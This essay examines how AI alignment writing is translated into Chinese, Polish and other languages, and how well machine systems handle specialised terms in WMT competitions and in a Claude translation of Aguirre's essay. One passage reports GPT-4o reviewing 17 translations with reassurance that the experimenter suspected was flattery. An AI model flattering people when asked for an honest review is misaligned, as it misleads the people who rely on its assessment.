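| Robustness | *lubangxing* | the sound of "robust" plus "-ness" |
| Controllability | *kekongxing* | ability to be controlled |
| Forward alignment | *qianxiang duiqi* | forward-direction alignment |
| Backward alignment | *houxiang duiqi* | backward-direction alignment |
| Scalable oversight | *kekuozhan jiandu* | expandable supervision |
| Reward hacking | *jiangli pojie* | cracking the reward |
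| Existential risk | *cunzaixing fengxian* | risk to existence |

Most of these are calques. The authors add the English in brackets for only two terms in the table, robustness and controllability. They leave "RICE" in Latin letters because the initials don't work in Chinese. They translate "corrigibility" as "ability to be corrected", which leaves out the system's willingness, but their definition adds that the system doesn't resist being shut down or given new goals.

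The early translation that worried Todd, with its echo of *Resident Evil*, did not lock in. The Chinese version of the survey uses both *cunzaixing fengxian* and *shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk", so no single term had replaced it. More importantly, the Chinese definition is narrower than the English one. The English survey defines existential risks as threats to "humanity's long-term potential" and warns that people often confuse them with extinction risks, which are only one kind. The Chinese version defines them as potential risks to humanity's long-term survival. A permanent worldwide dictatorship that killed nobody would count only under the English definition. No choice of term would have prevented this, because the change is in the explanation.

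A smaller error comes from Chinese homophones. The words for "power" and "rights" are both pronounced *quanli* but written with different characters, and in one place the Chinese version describes AI systems as seeking rights instead of power. It uses the correct characters elsewhere, so an attentive reader could work out the intended meaning.

Other researchers have used the four goals in English. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) discusses how far these goals would benefit from AI systems that understood the effects of their actions. Such a system could, for instance, explain why it expected a plan to threaten a particular human value. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) also reports the scheme in its review of the field. Two papers are modest evidence of influence, but they show that a classification from Beijing has entered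 the English-language literature.

### Translation or bilingual researchers?

China has a local research tradition, in that people there develop the field rather than only read about it. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, and named 11 key research groups. In July 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Another issue of the newsletter, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covers technical papers on the security of AI agents and the inner workings of neural networks.

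Some of this work goes beyond surveys. The Chinese version describes Safe RLHF, a method that members of the Peking group proposed in 2023 for training chatbots on human feedback. It trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a set limit. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, and another scores 6 and 1. Subtracting harm from helpfulness gives 6 and 5, which favors the more harmful answer, but a harm limit of 2 would rule that answer out. The real method applies its limit to average harm over many answers.

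Translation into Chinese probably had little to do with these technical results. The Peking researchers wrote their survey in English first, and even the Chinese version cites other Chinese researchers by their romanised names. Wang, Duan and colleagues also wrote *On the Essence and Prospect*, their review of alignment methods, in English, although most of them worked at Chinese universities or Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. These researchers could enter the field through a foreign language, as students at Tokyo's Imperial College of Engineering could in the 1870s. The Chinese version of the Peking survey may matter more to beginners, its stated audience.

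A vocabulary in the local language seems more useful outside technical research. Wang Huanchao's attack on value alignment and Gan and Peng's defence of a shared value were both written for Chinese readers, who were already familiar with the phrase *jiazhi duiqi*. Arguments about whose values an AI should have also need to reach officials, lawyers and the public, many of whom won't read them in English.

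A similar discussion has begun in Russian with Snetkov's 2025 paper and Makedonsky's 2026 paper. The two authors disagreed about the basic term, so original argument in Russian did not require a settled vocabulary, just as it had not in ninth-century Baghdad. But two papers don't amount to a research community, and both authors worked closely with English terms, so they are further examples of bilingual scholars.

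To measure what translation adds, someone would have to ask newcomers to the field which text first interested them and whether they could have read it in English. Open Philanthropy could have asked readers of the translations it funded. Comparing languages that received grants with those that didn't would be less reliable, because languages with active communities are more likely to have applicants. The Czech edition of *The Precipice* shows why the question about English matters. In Anna's account, the only person clearly recruited through the project is Anna herself, who read the book in English to translate it.

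## How reliable is machine translation of specialised terms?

Machine translation has made first drafts very cheap, but a fluent draft can still contain the wrong terms. The best systems of 2026 are reliable when given a glossary of approved translations. In the latest large test, they used the approved term about 95% of the time, almost as often as human translators did. Choosing the right term without a glossary is much harder, and newer language models have not solved this.

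### Why fluent systems get terms wrong

Translation systems learn from existing texts, where a word's everyday sense is usually more common than its technical one. In speech research, "pitch" means how high or low a voice sounds, and a French glossary of language technology translates it as *tonie*. In most English texts, the word refers to football grounds or sales talk. A system may identify the technical sense from the rest of the sentence, but it can't get the glossary's translation that way.

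Translation systems have few examples of new terms to learn from. A system trained before the release of *ciyuan*, for example, would mostly have learnt the older Chinese words for "token" or the English word itself.

A term may also have several equivalents in use at once, as "alignment" has in Polish. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, give the example of a "pull request", a programmer's proposal to change shared code. A system may translate it into Spanish as *solicitud de extracción*, which is understandable, but Spanish-speaking programmers use the English words because they see them on their screens. A system can't infer that usage from the meaning of the sentence.

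### Accuracy and consistency

Term accuracy is the share of a term's occurrences that a system translates with an accepted equivalent. Term consistency is the degree to which the term receives the same translation throughout a text. Suppose a report uses "reward" 40 times, and a system translates it 30 times as X and 10 times as Y. If the glossary accepts only Y,

accuracy = 10/40 = 25%,

but the commonest translation covers 30 occurrences, so

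consistency = 30/40 = 75%.

If the glossary accepts both words, accuracy rises to 100% and consistency stays at 75%. If it doesn't accept X, a system that always wrote X would score 100% for consistency and 0% for accuracy.

Some researchers instead measure consistency by comparing each occurrence with the first, which gives 25% if the report begins with Y. Others count how often two successive occurrences match. This gives 97% (38 of 39 pairs) if all the Xs come before all the Ys, but 49% (19 pairs) if each Y stands alone between two Xs. In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of definition can change which system ranks first.

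Counting how often a translation uses the glossary's terms is harder in languages with many word endings. The Polish for "camshaft" is *wał rozrządu*, but in a sample translation from WMT (2026), the Conference on Machine Translation, it appears as *wału rozrządu* and *wale rozrządu*, depending on the grammar of the sentence. Scoring programs therefore reduce words to their dictionary forms before comparing them with the glossary.

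### The 2026 results

WMT runs competitions in which teams translate the same texts, and its fourth competition on terminology was part of its October 2026 conference in Budapest. In the main track, competitors translated documents of about 2,000 words from English into Polish or from Spanish into Basque. The texts were about engineering, and the English-to-Polish texts also included some medicine. Competitors received one glossary for each collection of documents, so many of its entries were irrelevant to any one page.

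Liao and Melero, who entered their own system, report the official scores of the top eight of 22 entries. The table gives five of these eight, with the human translation for comparison.

| Translation | Accuracy, Polish | Accuracy, Basque | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
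| SalamandraTA (Liao and Melero) | 93.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% |

Five of the best eight systems used the approved Polish terms more often than the human translators did, but this doesn't make them better translators. The Polish glossary gave *klapa bagażnika* for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", the British and American names for the same part of a car. A system that followed the glossary would translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as "both the *klapa bagażnika* and the *klapa bagażnika*". A human editor would remove the repetition and lose a point for it. Once a system scores as high as a human, a higher score may only mean that it follows the glossary more literally.

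Automatic measures of general quality can be wrong in the opposite way. Liao and Melero used a program that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, and it gave a higher score to a version of the sentence that replaced the second *klapa bagażnika* with an unapproved synonym. They therefore had their system accept a revision only if it raised the estimated quality without lowering term accuracy.

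### Why competitors also received random words

The 2025 competition shows more clearly how much a glossary helps. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence track with 20 systems from 13 teams. The systems translated online help from the software company SAP from English into German, Russian and Spanish, with 500 test sentences for each language and usually one or two glossary terms per sentence.

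Teams had to translate everything three times: without a glossary, with the correct one, and with a list of random words from the sentence and their translations. The random list was needed because a glossary supplies the approved terms but also reveals part of the human translation against which the organisers score the result. A list of ordinary words reveals a similar amount of that translation without containing the terms, so the difference between the scores with the correct and random lists measures how much the terms themselves help.

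The quality scores below use chrF++, which measures how closely the letters and words of a machine translation match those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Quality, no glossary | Quality, random words | Quality, correct glossary | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, correct glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 49% | 99% |
| DuTerm | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 47% | 98% |
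| Laniqo | 55.0 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 43% | 99% |
| LC-primary | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 39% | 70% |

The correct glossary improved the quality score of o3-term-guide, which used an OpenAI model, by 7.4 points. A list of random words improved it by 4.5, so the correct terms account for only the remaining 2.9. For weaker systems such as LC-primary, the correct glossary hardly helped more than random words. In the 2023 competition, the two kinds of list had helped about equally, which led researchers to doubt that terms were especially important.

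A sentence can contain the approved term and still be a poor translation. Laniqo had the highest term accuracy in the competition, at 99.3%, but scored more than nine points below o3-term-guide on general quality.

Consistency scores barely separated the systems. CurTermNLLB, a small translation model, used the approved term only 63% of the time but scored 88.0% for consistency, slightly above o3-term-guide's 87.7%. When Semenov and colleagues instead measured consistency against the glossary's translation, the systems ranked almost the same as they did for accuracy. They suggest that future researchers could often skip the consistency measure, which takes more work to compute.

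### How well do systems do without the right glossary?

When given random words, o3-term-guide used the approved term about half the time. This is roughly how often a good system would choose the approved term by itself, but it probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary texts. SAP's editors had produced the translations by correcting machine output, and the organisers kept sentences in which the editors had corrected a term. The test therefore concentrated on terms that a machine had already got wrong. Many of the approved terms were also SAP's preferred wording, which an outsider couldn't be expected to guess.

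Newer models have not done better on this part of the test. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization* (Di Rosa, 2026) describes a commercial system that passes each text through four language models, which analyse, translate, edit and review it in turn. The best version used GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its general quality without a glossary was about 5 points higher than that of o3-term-guide, and its accuracy with the correct glossary was 99.4%. With random words, however, its accuracy was 50.1%, almost the same as the older system's. The newer models translated better overall but still lacked SAP's terminology.

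### Long financial documents

The 2025 competition also had a document track, which received only four submissions. Entrants translated chapters from the annual reports of Hong Kong's monetary authority between English and Chinese. Each chapter was up to 2,000 English words long. Each glossary covered a whole report and had up to 1,000 entries.

The best system, Command A, averaged 84% accuracy, and the others scored between 73% and 80%. The organisers' baseline, a small OpenAI model that received the entire glossary in its instructions, scored 55%. Accuracy could also vary widely with the target language. MeGuMa, which generates several translations and picks one, scored 97% into Chinese but only 62% into English.

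Length is one likely reason for the lower scores, but it can't be the only one, because Command A did slightly better on the documents than on the sentences, where it had scored 80%. The subject and languages also differed, and the scoring was stricter. In the sentence track, a term counted as correct if its approved translation appeared anywhere in the sentence. In the document track, the scorers compared how often the term appeared in the original with how often its approved translation appeared in the output. If a term appeared four times and a translator replaced the last one with "it", the translator would score 75% for that term.

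The scorers then averaged the accuracy scores for each term, so a rare term counted as much as a common one. If the report that used "reward" 40 times also used one other term twice, and the system translated that term correctly both times, the system's average accuracy would be (25% + 100%)/2, or 62.5%. Yet only 12 of the 42 occurrences (29%) would be correct.

Consistency was higher in documents (87–92%) than in sentences. Semenov and colleagues suggest that a system translating a long text can copy its earlier choices. This helps if the earlier choice was right, but otherwise the system may repeat the mistake throughout.

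In 2026, accuracy was around 95%, much higher than for these financial documents. But the languages and subjects had changed again, and WMT had revised its measure, so not all of the difference is due to progress.

### GIST and the agreement of older systems

*Towards Global AI Inclusivity* (Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2024) presents GIST, a dataset of about 5,000 AI terms with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian. A language model extracted most of the terms from 879 award-winning conference papers published between 2000 and 2023, and three AI specialists removed unsuitable ones. For each term and language, ten paid online workers who said they knew the field each suggested a translation. GPT-4o then compared these ten translations with one from Google Translate and chose the best.

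The researchers had first tried to do without people. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google Translate to translate the terms, and checked how often all three gave exactly the same answer. The three systems agreed on only about 15% of terms in most of the languages, with a low of 10% in Arabic and a high of 43% in Chinese. These systems are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

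Even in 2024, exact agreement made the systems look worse than they were. If a term has two equally good translations and each system picks one at random, the chance that all three agree is

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4.

If a term has three good translations and each of three systems picks one at random, the chance that all three agree is 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9, or 11%. Three systems that never made a mistake could therefore agree as rarely as the real ones did. A different word ending or word order also counts as disagreement.

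Many AI terms have more than one good translation. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed raters two different translations of the same term, each picked from the suggestions by a different method. The raters called both good in 46–57% of cases, depending on the language, and both bad in less than 5%. Systems that learnt from similar texts can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a translation is accurate.

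Chinese may have scored highest partly because its nouns have no endings, though the systems agreed far less in Japanese, whose nouns don't change either. Japanese translators often have to choose between a native word and a borrowed one, as with *araimento*. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini which AI terms specialists usually translate instead of borrowing from English, and its answers came to 95% of terms in Chinese and 54% in Japanese. These figures are a model's estimates, not counts, but they are consistent with the lower agreement in Japanese.

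GIST gives only one translation of each term in each language. This makes it convenient as a glossary, but a test that used it as the only answer key would mark many good translations wrong.

### Ways to give a system a glossary

One method forces the approved terms into the translation as the system writes it. According to Liao and Melero, this makes translation slower and less fluent. Another method finds the words used for each term in the finished draft and replaces them with the approved ones. Liu and colleagues found that these replacements usually helped a little in Chinese and Japanese but often made Arabic, French and Russian translations worse. In those languages, a new noun may need a different ending, and the words around it may also have to change.

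Giving GPT-4o-mini the draft and the relevant entries from the GIST glossary, then asking it to revise the text, worked better and improved nearly every score. But GPT-4o had also been used to update the terms in the reference translations, apparently from the same glossary, so a draft that adopted GIST's terms was likely to match the references better whether or not readers would have preferred it.

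Most recent systems receive the glossary in their instructions, and their accuracy can depend on how much of it they receive at once. In Di Rosa's tests of a chain of four models, accuracy was 94% when each sentence came with its own terms, but 72% when a batch of sentences came with a single combined list. Di Rosa thinks the models tidied the list and dropped a term after using it once. A single GPT-5 model with a combined list scored about 73%, so the use of a chain did not cause the drop. Liao and Melero avoid the problem by splitting documents into passages of about 500 words and supplying only the entries that occur in each passage. However, if their program fails to recognise an inflected form of a term, the translation model does not receive the entry.

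The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy. Di Rosa raised it from 93.9% to 97.5% by telling the models more firmly to use the glossary. An older set of models, including GPT-4o, had scored 98.4% without the firmer wording, so newer models are not necessarily better at following a glossary.

Developers can also train a model to follow glossaries. Liao and Melero noticed that many training examples are useless for this because the model would have chosen the glossary's term anyway. They trained several copies of a model on equal numbers of examples and varied only the share of "hard" ones, in which the model's own translation had missed at least one approved term. Accuracy was 78.7% with no hard examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. Random selection from their data reached 88.5%, because about half of those examples were hard. Choosing only hard examples therefore gained little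 over random selection in this case.

The largest improvement was in Russian, from 70.5% to 86.2%, although the terminology examples contained no Russian. The model had evidently learnt the general skill of using a glossary, not just a list of words. This is promising for languages with few training examples.

### Scientific papers

Dahan and colleagues tested how well four language models translate research about language technology, the field that produces translation systems. They used 32 English papers and ten conference talks, all of which had French versions, and scored the translations against a French glossary of 1,642 concepts. The models were medium-sized, with 8 to 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the strongest commercial systems may do better.

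| Text | Human accuracy | Models without glossary | Models with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 81.5% | 78–80% | 85–89% |
| Talks | 72.3% | 70–74% | 78–87% |

Even without a glossary, the models used the listed French terms about as often as people did. They had an easier task than the systems translating SAP's help pages, because the terms were in general use in a well-documented field and French has plenty of scientific text.

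The human scores also show that the measure is too strict for this kind of writing. In one sentence, the French version translates "reported speech" first as *parole rapportée* and then as *discours rapporté*, both correct. French academic authors often vary their words to avoid repetition. For 34% of the concepts, the human French versions used more distinct terms than the English papers did. The models did this for 29–32% of concepts without a glossary and 24–25% with one.

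Dahan and colleagues argue that a glossary can suppress useful variation as well as mistakes. They scored how well translations keep the relationship between a full term and its variants, for example by using an abbreviation where the English switches from "reinforcement learning" to "RL". They report that the glossary lowered this score for every model, but their figures show this only for the papers. For the talks, the score fell for two models and rose for the other two. The measure is useful for finding differences between translations, but it is a poor guide to quality because the human versions of the papers scored lowest of all, at 66%. One model's fall from 73% to 67% therefore brought it closer to human practice.

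Whether variation is a fault depends on the reader. An expert knows that *parole rapportée* and *discours rapporté* mean the same thing, but a beginner may think they are two concepts, especially in a new field with no dictionary.

### Can a model check the terms?

A second model could check a translation when nobody has time to. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o found 185 of the 289 terminology errors (64%) in translations by master's students. That would help an editor, but a model that misses more than a third of the errors can't replace one.

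Models can also report errors that aren't there. Semenov and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to mark the financial translations, and gave both models the correct terms. GPT-5's marking showed that the glossary had reduced the errors of all four translation systems, while GPT-4o's showed that it had made two of them much worse. The researchers checked the marking and found that GPT-4o had sometimes flagged terms that matched the glossary exactly. Both models are old by now, but a simple program that searches for the approved term avoids this mistake and costs almost nothing.

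### Languages with little scientific text

The Basque results from 2026 are encouraging because Basque has far fewer speakers and much less technical writing than German or French. With a glossary supplied by the organisers, the best systems used the approved Basque term about 96% of the time, but the test does not show which terms they would have used without one.

Results for Turkish are weaker. Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues built a collection of 3,300 English scientific sentences with Turkish translations and 10,157 expert-approved term pairs (*Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, 2026). They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and competing teams' entries. In one task, the systems had to correct a translation using hints from an expert. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), the organisers' summary, reports that models were still well behind human experts at following expert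 terminology and tended to return to the Turkish terms they had already learned.

In another task, systems had to use a glossary to find and correct the terms in a whole translation. A model with only 4 billion parameters, further trained for the task, did better than GPT-5.2. Specialised training can therefore make up for size, if someone has collected the expert translations to train on.

*CRITICS* (2026), the outline of a project to translate scholarly texts into Lithuanian, Basque and other languages, notes that research on translation by language models has paid little attention to languages with few resources. It cites promising early results for Lithuanian. SIGTURK, the group behind the Turkish competition, thinks that experts in each subject should ideally decide how to translate its terms. In a language with little scientific writing, these experts can't always compile a glossary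 from terms already in use, so they may have to choose the words themselves, as Fryer and Xu did for the chemical elements.

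## How well do machines translate writing about alignment?

Writing about alignment is harder to translate than a software manual because it contains metaphors, careful qualifications and unsettled terms. The most direct test of machine translation on such writing is an informal one from 2025. *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes how one person used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to translate a long essay into 17 languages for about $45. The translations that people checked were readable but clumsy, and some of the terms were doubtful.

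### One essay in 17 languages

The essay was *Keep The Future Human* by Aguirre (2025), which takes two to three hours to read. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. He argues that nobody should build AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until someone can guarantee they are secure.

The experimenter spoke fluent Dutch, could more or less read Spanish, and knew none of the other languages, which included Mandarin, Arabic, Greek and Latvian. Claude first read the whole essay and wrote a summary and a glossary. It then translated each chapter separately, using the same summary and glossary, and the experimenter's program joined the chapters. The experimenter adjusted the instructions to improve the Dutch and hoped the other languages would improve too.

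People had approved the glossaries used in the terminology competitions. Here Claude wrote its own glossary, which could keep a term's translation consistent across chapters but couldn't ensure that it was correct.

Some translations also stopped too early. The experimenter had limited each chapter to about 16,000 tokens of output, and languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same text. The first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,464 in Spanish and 3,309 in Greek. If those ratios held throughout, the longest English chapter that would fit was

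16,000 × 1,051/1,464 ≈ 11,500 tokens for Spanish, and

16,000 × 1,051/3,309 ≈ 5,100 tokens for Greek.

Raising the limit would solve this, but only if somebody notices that the end of a chapter is missing.

### What happened to the terms

Where a language had a Wikipedia article on AI alignment, Claude usually used the same word as the article. Polish and Russian were exceptions. In Polish, Claude chose *wyrównanie* ("levelling"), although its glossary also listed *dostosowywanie*, the word Polish effective altruists had settled on. In Russian, it chose *vyravnivanie*, which also means "levelling", while Wikipedia uses *soglasovanie*. The Russian choice is easier to defend because Snetkov used the same word in a philosophy journal.

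Claude kept the English word "alignment" in Dutch and German. In Danish it switched between "alignment" and a Danish term, even though it had the same glossary for every chapter. A beginner might have taken the two terms for different concepts. The Malay term, *penjajaran*, seems to refer to physically lining things up, whereas the Indonesian Wikipedia article uses a word for harmonising.

The essay also plays on the letters of AGI, which normally stand for "artificial general intelligence". Aguirre changes the first word to "autonomous", so that the letters match the three properties he thinks are dangerous in combination: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The wordplay works in French, where the words are *autonomie*, *généralité* and *intelligence*. In Polish, "generality" became *ogólność*, which gives A-O-I, and in Dutch it became *algemene toepasbaarheid*, which gives A-A-I. When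 the experimenter asked for a Dutch version of the essay's diagram, Claude and GPT-4o both wrote *generaliteit*, which begins with G but is unnatural in Dutch. The experimenter kept the English diagrams. Printing the English words beside the Polish ones would have explained the letters without preserving the wordplay.

The essay's main metaphor was also difficult to translate. *We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the essay's Keep the Future Human website, urges people to "close the gates on AGI", meaning to keep it out. A Polish reader found that the translation had "before AGI" in one place and "for AGI" in another, instead of "to AGI". A glossary of technical terms would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in a preposition.

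### What the readers thought

The Polish reader still found the translation "overall pretty good". A French reader said that the translation kept the content but was soulless and recognisably written by an AI. A Greek reader considered the literal meaning accurate but noticed that Claude had translated idioms word for word, in ways no Greek would write. The experimenter thought the Dutch was fine but clunky.

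These comments cover only four of the 17 languages. The reviewers were the experimenter and friends, who knew a machine had done the work. They didn't count errors or compare the result with a human translation. The trial used a single essay and Claude Sonnet 4, which far stronger models have since replaced. The trial is useful for showing what kinds of mistakes to look for, but it is a poor guide to how many a current model would make.

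The $45 price works out to about $2.65 for each of the 17 languages, including the cost of having Claude write the program. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants for translating material on effective altruism, catastrophic risks and related subjects. Those grants covered many texts and the people who worked on them, while the $45 didn't pay for any reviewers.

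### Later projects and recent books

Most of the more recent evidence comes from people who publish translations rather than test them. Rose Reader's *Democratising access to the world's best ideas*, a project that features a February 2026 essay on AI, translates with GPT-5.2 and has human reviewers check the results.

Newer models may also make the mistake of modernising a text. The mathematician David Michael Roberts (2026) used a language model to translate a French paper from the 1930s and a Russian one from the 1940s into English. The model updated the mathematical language and added ideas that weren't necessarily in the originals, which Google Translate and DeepL had never done. Something similar could happen to writing about alignment, because the meaning of "alignment" has shifted since 2015. A model that follows current usage might make an early article about steering very capable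 AI sound like one about training chatbots.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was more cautious with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Foreign publishers arranged translations of the book. MIRI looked for professional translators and fluent second readers in eight languages for the accompanying website, which it expected to be between 150,000 and 300,000 words long. Translators could use AI, but MIRI wanted several skilled people to read both versions, because it didn't want to send thousands of readers to pages it couldn't confirm it agreed with.

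The British government published the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence by 100 experts, in English on 29 January 2025. On 18 February it added translations of only the executive summary, in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Officials who read only those languages could learn the conclusions but not examine the evidence behind them. Readers sometimes depended on journalists as well. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the race to build advanced AI, reached some Dutch readers through a summary, and the New York Times translated its own coverage of it into Spanish.

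### Should everything be translated automatically?

Somebody considering a larger effort asked on an online forum, *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?* The questioner thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated well when told not to be too literal. Many people who don't speak English would presumably want to know about a technology that might kill them, and translation had become very cheap. Another participant added that most people outside English-speaking countries rely on local elites to decide which ideas deserve attention. A forum that translated every post would also let people who don't speak English reply in their own language.

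The main objection was that even native English speakers often ignore or misunderstand warnings about subtle details, such as why the first solution that comes to mind won't work. Translation is especially likely to garble such details. Suppose an article says that good behaviour in tests is not by itself evidence that a model is safe. If the translation leaves out "by itself", readers may conclude that tests are worthless.

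The questioner agreed that this would be bad for a young researcher studying an article closely, but thought translation was still worthwhile, especially for people who only wanted a general understanding. That seems right for news and introductions, but less convincing for technical arguments, whose readers may build on a mistake. The questioner also told Gemini to put natural Dutch above a literal match with the English. This could have removed the stiffness that the French and Greek readers disliked, but it gives a model more freedom to drop an awkward qualification.

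In *Thoughts on automated AI translation*, a discussion among users of forum software, one user compares good-enough translation to an accessibility feature and says that forums aren't well suited to complex arguments anyway. This is reasonable for bug reports, but much of the alignment literature consists of complex arguments on forums. In *gewind's Quick takes*, gewind (2026), a native German speaker, asked the Effective Altruism Forum in February to reconsider translating its posts by default. Gewind had noticed automatically translated Reddit posts in German search results, and thought many German policymakers and donors would be open to the movement's ideas but wouldn't read them in English.

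Some organisations already publish machine translations. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, automatically translates each new report into all the languages it supports, according to its *Rapport d'incident multilingue*. The Future of Life Institute warns visitors to its website that some translations are machine-generated and invites them to report problems or submit better versions. The warning is sensible, but readers who know no English can report only what looks odd, so they will miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

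### Why translating back can hide a mistake

One participant in the forum debate suggested translating an article into Dutch and back into English, then checking whether important details were preserved. In this method, called back-translation, the second translator should not see the original, and checkers treat any discrepancy as a sign of error (Tyupa, 2011, *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*). The method appeals to people who can't read the target language because they only have to compare two English texts.

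However, it can approve a bad term and reject a good one. The third column below gives plausible back-translations, not results from a test.

| English | Translation | Plausible back-translation | What a checker would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| alignment | Polish *wyrównanie* | alignment | Correct |
| alignment | Polish *dostosowywanie* | adaptation | Possible error |
| alignment | Japanese *araimento* | alignment | Correct |
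| power-seeking | Spanish *búsqueda de energía* | energy-seeking | Error |

A translator can easily turn *wyrównanie* back into "alignment" because lining things up is one of its meanings, but a Polish reader, who never sees the English, may think of levelling. *Dostosowywanie* describes the concept better but translates back to a different English word. *Araimento* translates back perfectly because it is the English word in Japanese spelling, but a Japanese beginner may not understand it.

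The Spanish example is a real mistake that back-translation would probably catch. Dataconomy's *AI alineación* (2025) uses *búsqueda de energía* for what was evidently "power-seeking", the tendency of an AI system to acquire resources and influence, but *energía* means power in the physical sense, such as electricity.

Back-translation only tests whether the second translation reverses the first. Two translators who agreed on a nonsense word for each term would pass. A model used in both directions may pass for a similar reason, by linking the same two words each way even when the translation is wrong. The forum participant who proposed the test also pointed out that the English article is probably in the model's training data, which could help the model restore the original wording.

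Survey researchers have found these weaknesses in practice. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, studied records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the original questionnaire, they didn't consistently find the same faults. Behr also compared the official results with native speakers' checks of the translations themselves, and found that back-translation had uncovered some real problems but raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

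Even so, Bundgaard and Nisbeth Brøgger (2018) report in *Don't Fix Bad Translations* that the health sciences regard back-translation as the gold standard, although they have no agreed guidelines for it. LangPro, a translation agency, warns in *Back translation* that a bad or literal translation often produces an excellent back-translation, and that the method may not reveal incorrect technical terms. Back-translation is still an easy way to find a missing paragraph or a lost "not", and it would have revealed that the Greek chapters were truncated.

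### Who else could check?

A bilingual expert can compare the two texts and would probably object to *búsqueda de energía* at once. But a Polish alignment researcher who knows the English term may read *wyrównanie*, automatically think of "alignment", and not notice how strange the Polish would seem to anyone else. The questioner on the forum relied on a Dutch-speaking colleague, who found some problems but was satisfied overall. Another participant recommended trying a language less similar to English, or giving the English text to one bilingual person and the translation to another and having them discuss it.

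The same participant thought it would be even better to ask people who speak no English and don't know that the text is a translation. They can't use English to repair a bad sentence, so their answers show what the words convey on their own. But they can't tell whether a clear and plausible paragraph matches the original. They are best at testing terms and explanations, and someone else has to check for omissions.

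Having a second model criticise the translations is much cheaper than either. The experimenter asked GPT-4o to do this for all 17. It always suggested changes but described the translations as mostly fine, which the experimenter suspected was flattery.

GPT-4o was more useful when given a narrower task. When asked generally to review the translation, it had given reassurance, but its explanation of the everyday senses of *wyrównanie* was enough for someone who knew no Polish to suspect that the term was wrong. It seems better to ask a model what a word ordinarily means, without mentioning the English term, and then have a person decide whether that meaning fits.

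### A procedure for one term

A Polish group preparing a glossary should first define "alignment" without using the word, for example as the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A borderline case makes the definition easier to apply. For instance, a chatbot that willingly helps its user commit fraud can still be aligned under this definition. If an article uses "alignment" to mean getting good outcomes for the world, that meaning needs a separate entry or an explanation.

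The group then lists meanings that the Polish term should not suggest, such as making AI treat everyone equally, raising it to human ability, complying with a law, or getting people to agree about values.

Next, the group collects examples of local usage from researchers, lawyers, journalists and officials. Spanish speakers could do this quickly, because the obvious word, *alineación*, is already in use. *Alineación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Gómez, 2025), an academic paper from Uruguay, has it in the title. Polish has several competing terms, so the group should note who uses each one and in what sense. It should also set aside pages that seem to be machine-translated. Otherwise a word that a model produced could appear on a few websites and then be counted as evidence that Poles use it.

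The resulting entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | The effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend |
| Preferred term | *dostosowywanie*, with "alignment" in brackets at first use |
| Avoid | *wyrównanie*; also *zgodność*, except for compliance with rules |
| "Misaligned" | A phrase saying that the system pursues unintended goals |
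| Next review | December 2027 |

"Misaligned" needs its own line because the obvious Polish adjective, *niedostosowany*, is also the usual word for socially maladjusted young people.

Before publishing the entry, the group should test it on Poles who don't read English. Half of them read a short passage with *dostosowywanie* and the rest read the same passage with *wyrównanie*. All of them then say what the developers are trying to achieve, choosing between the intended meaning and those on the list of meanings to avoid. Suppose that 5 of 40 readers in the first group and 14 of 40 in the second think the aim is equal treatment. The shares are 12.5% and 35%, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about

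2 × √(0.125 × 0.875/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If both groups did badly, the group should rewrite the explanation before looking for yet another word.

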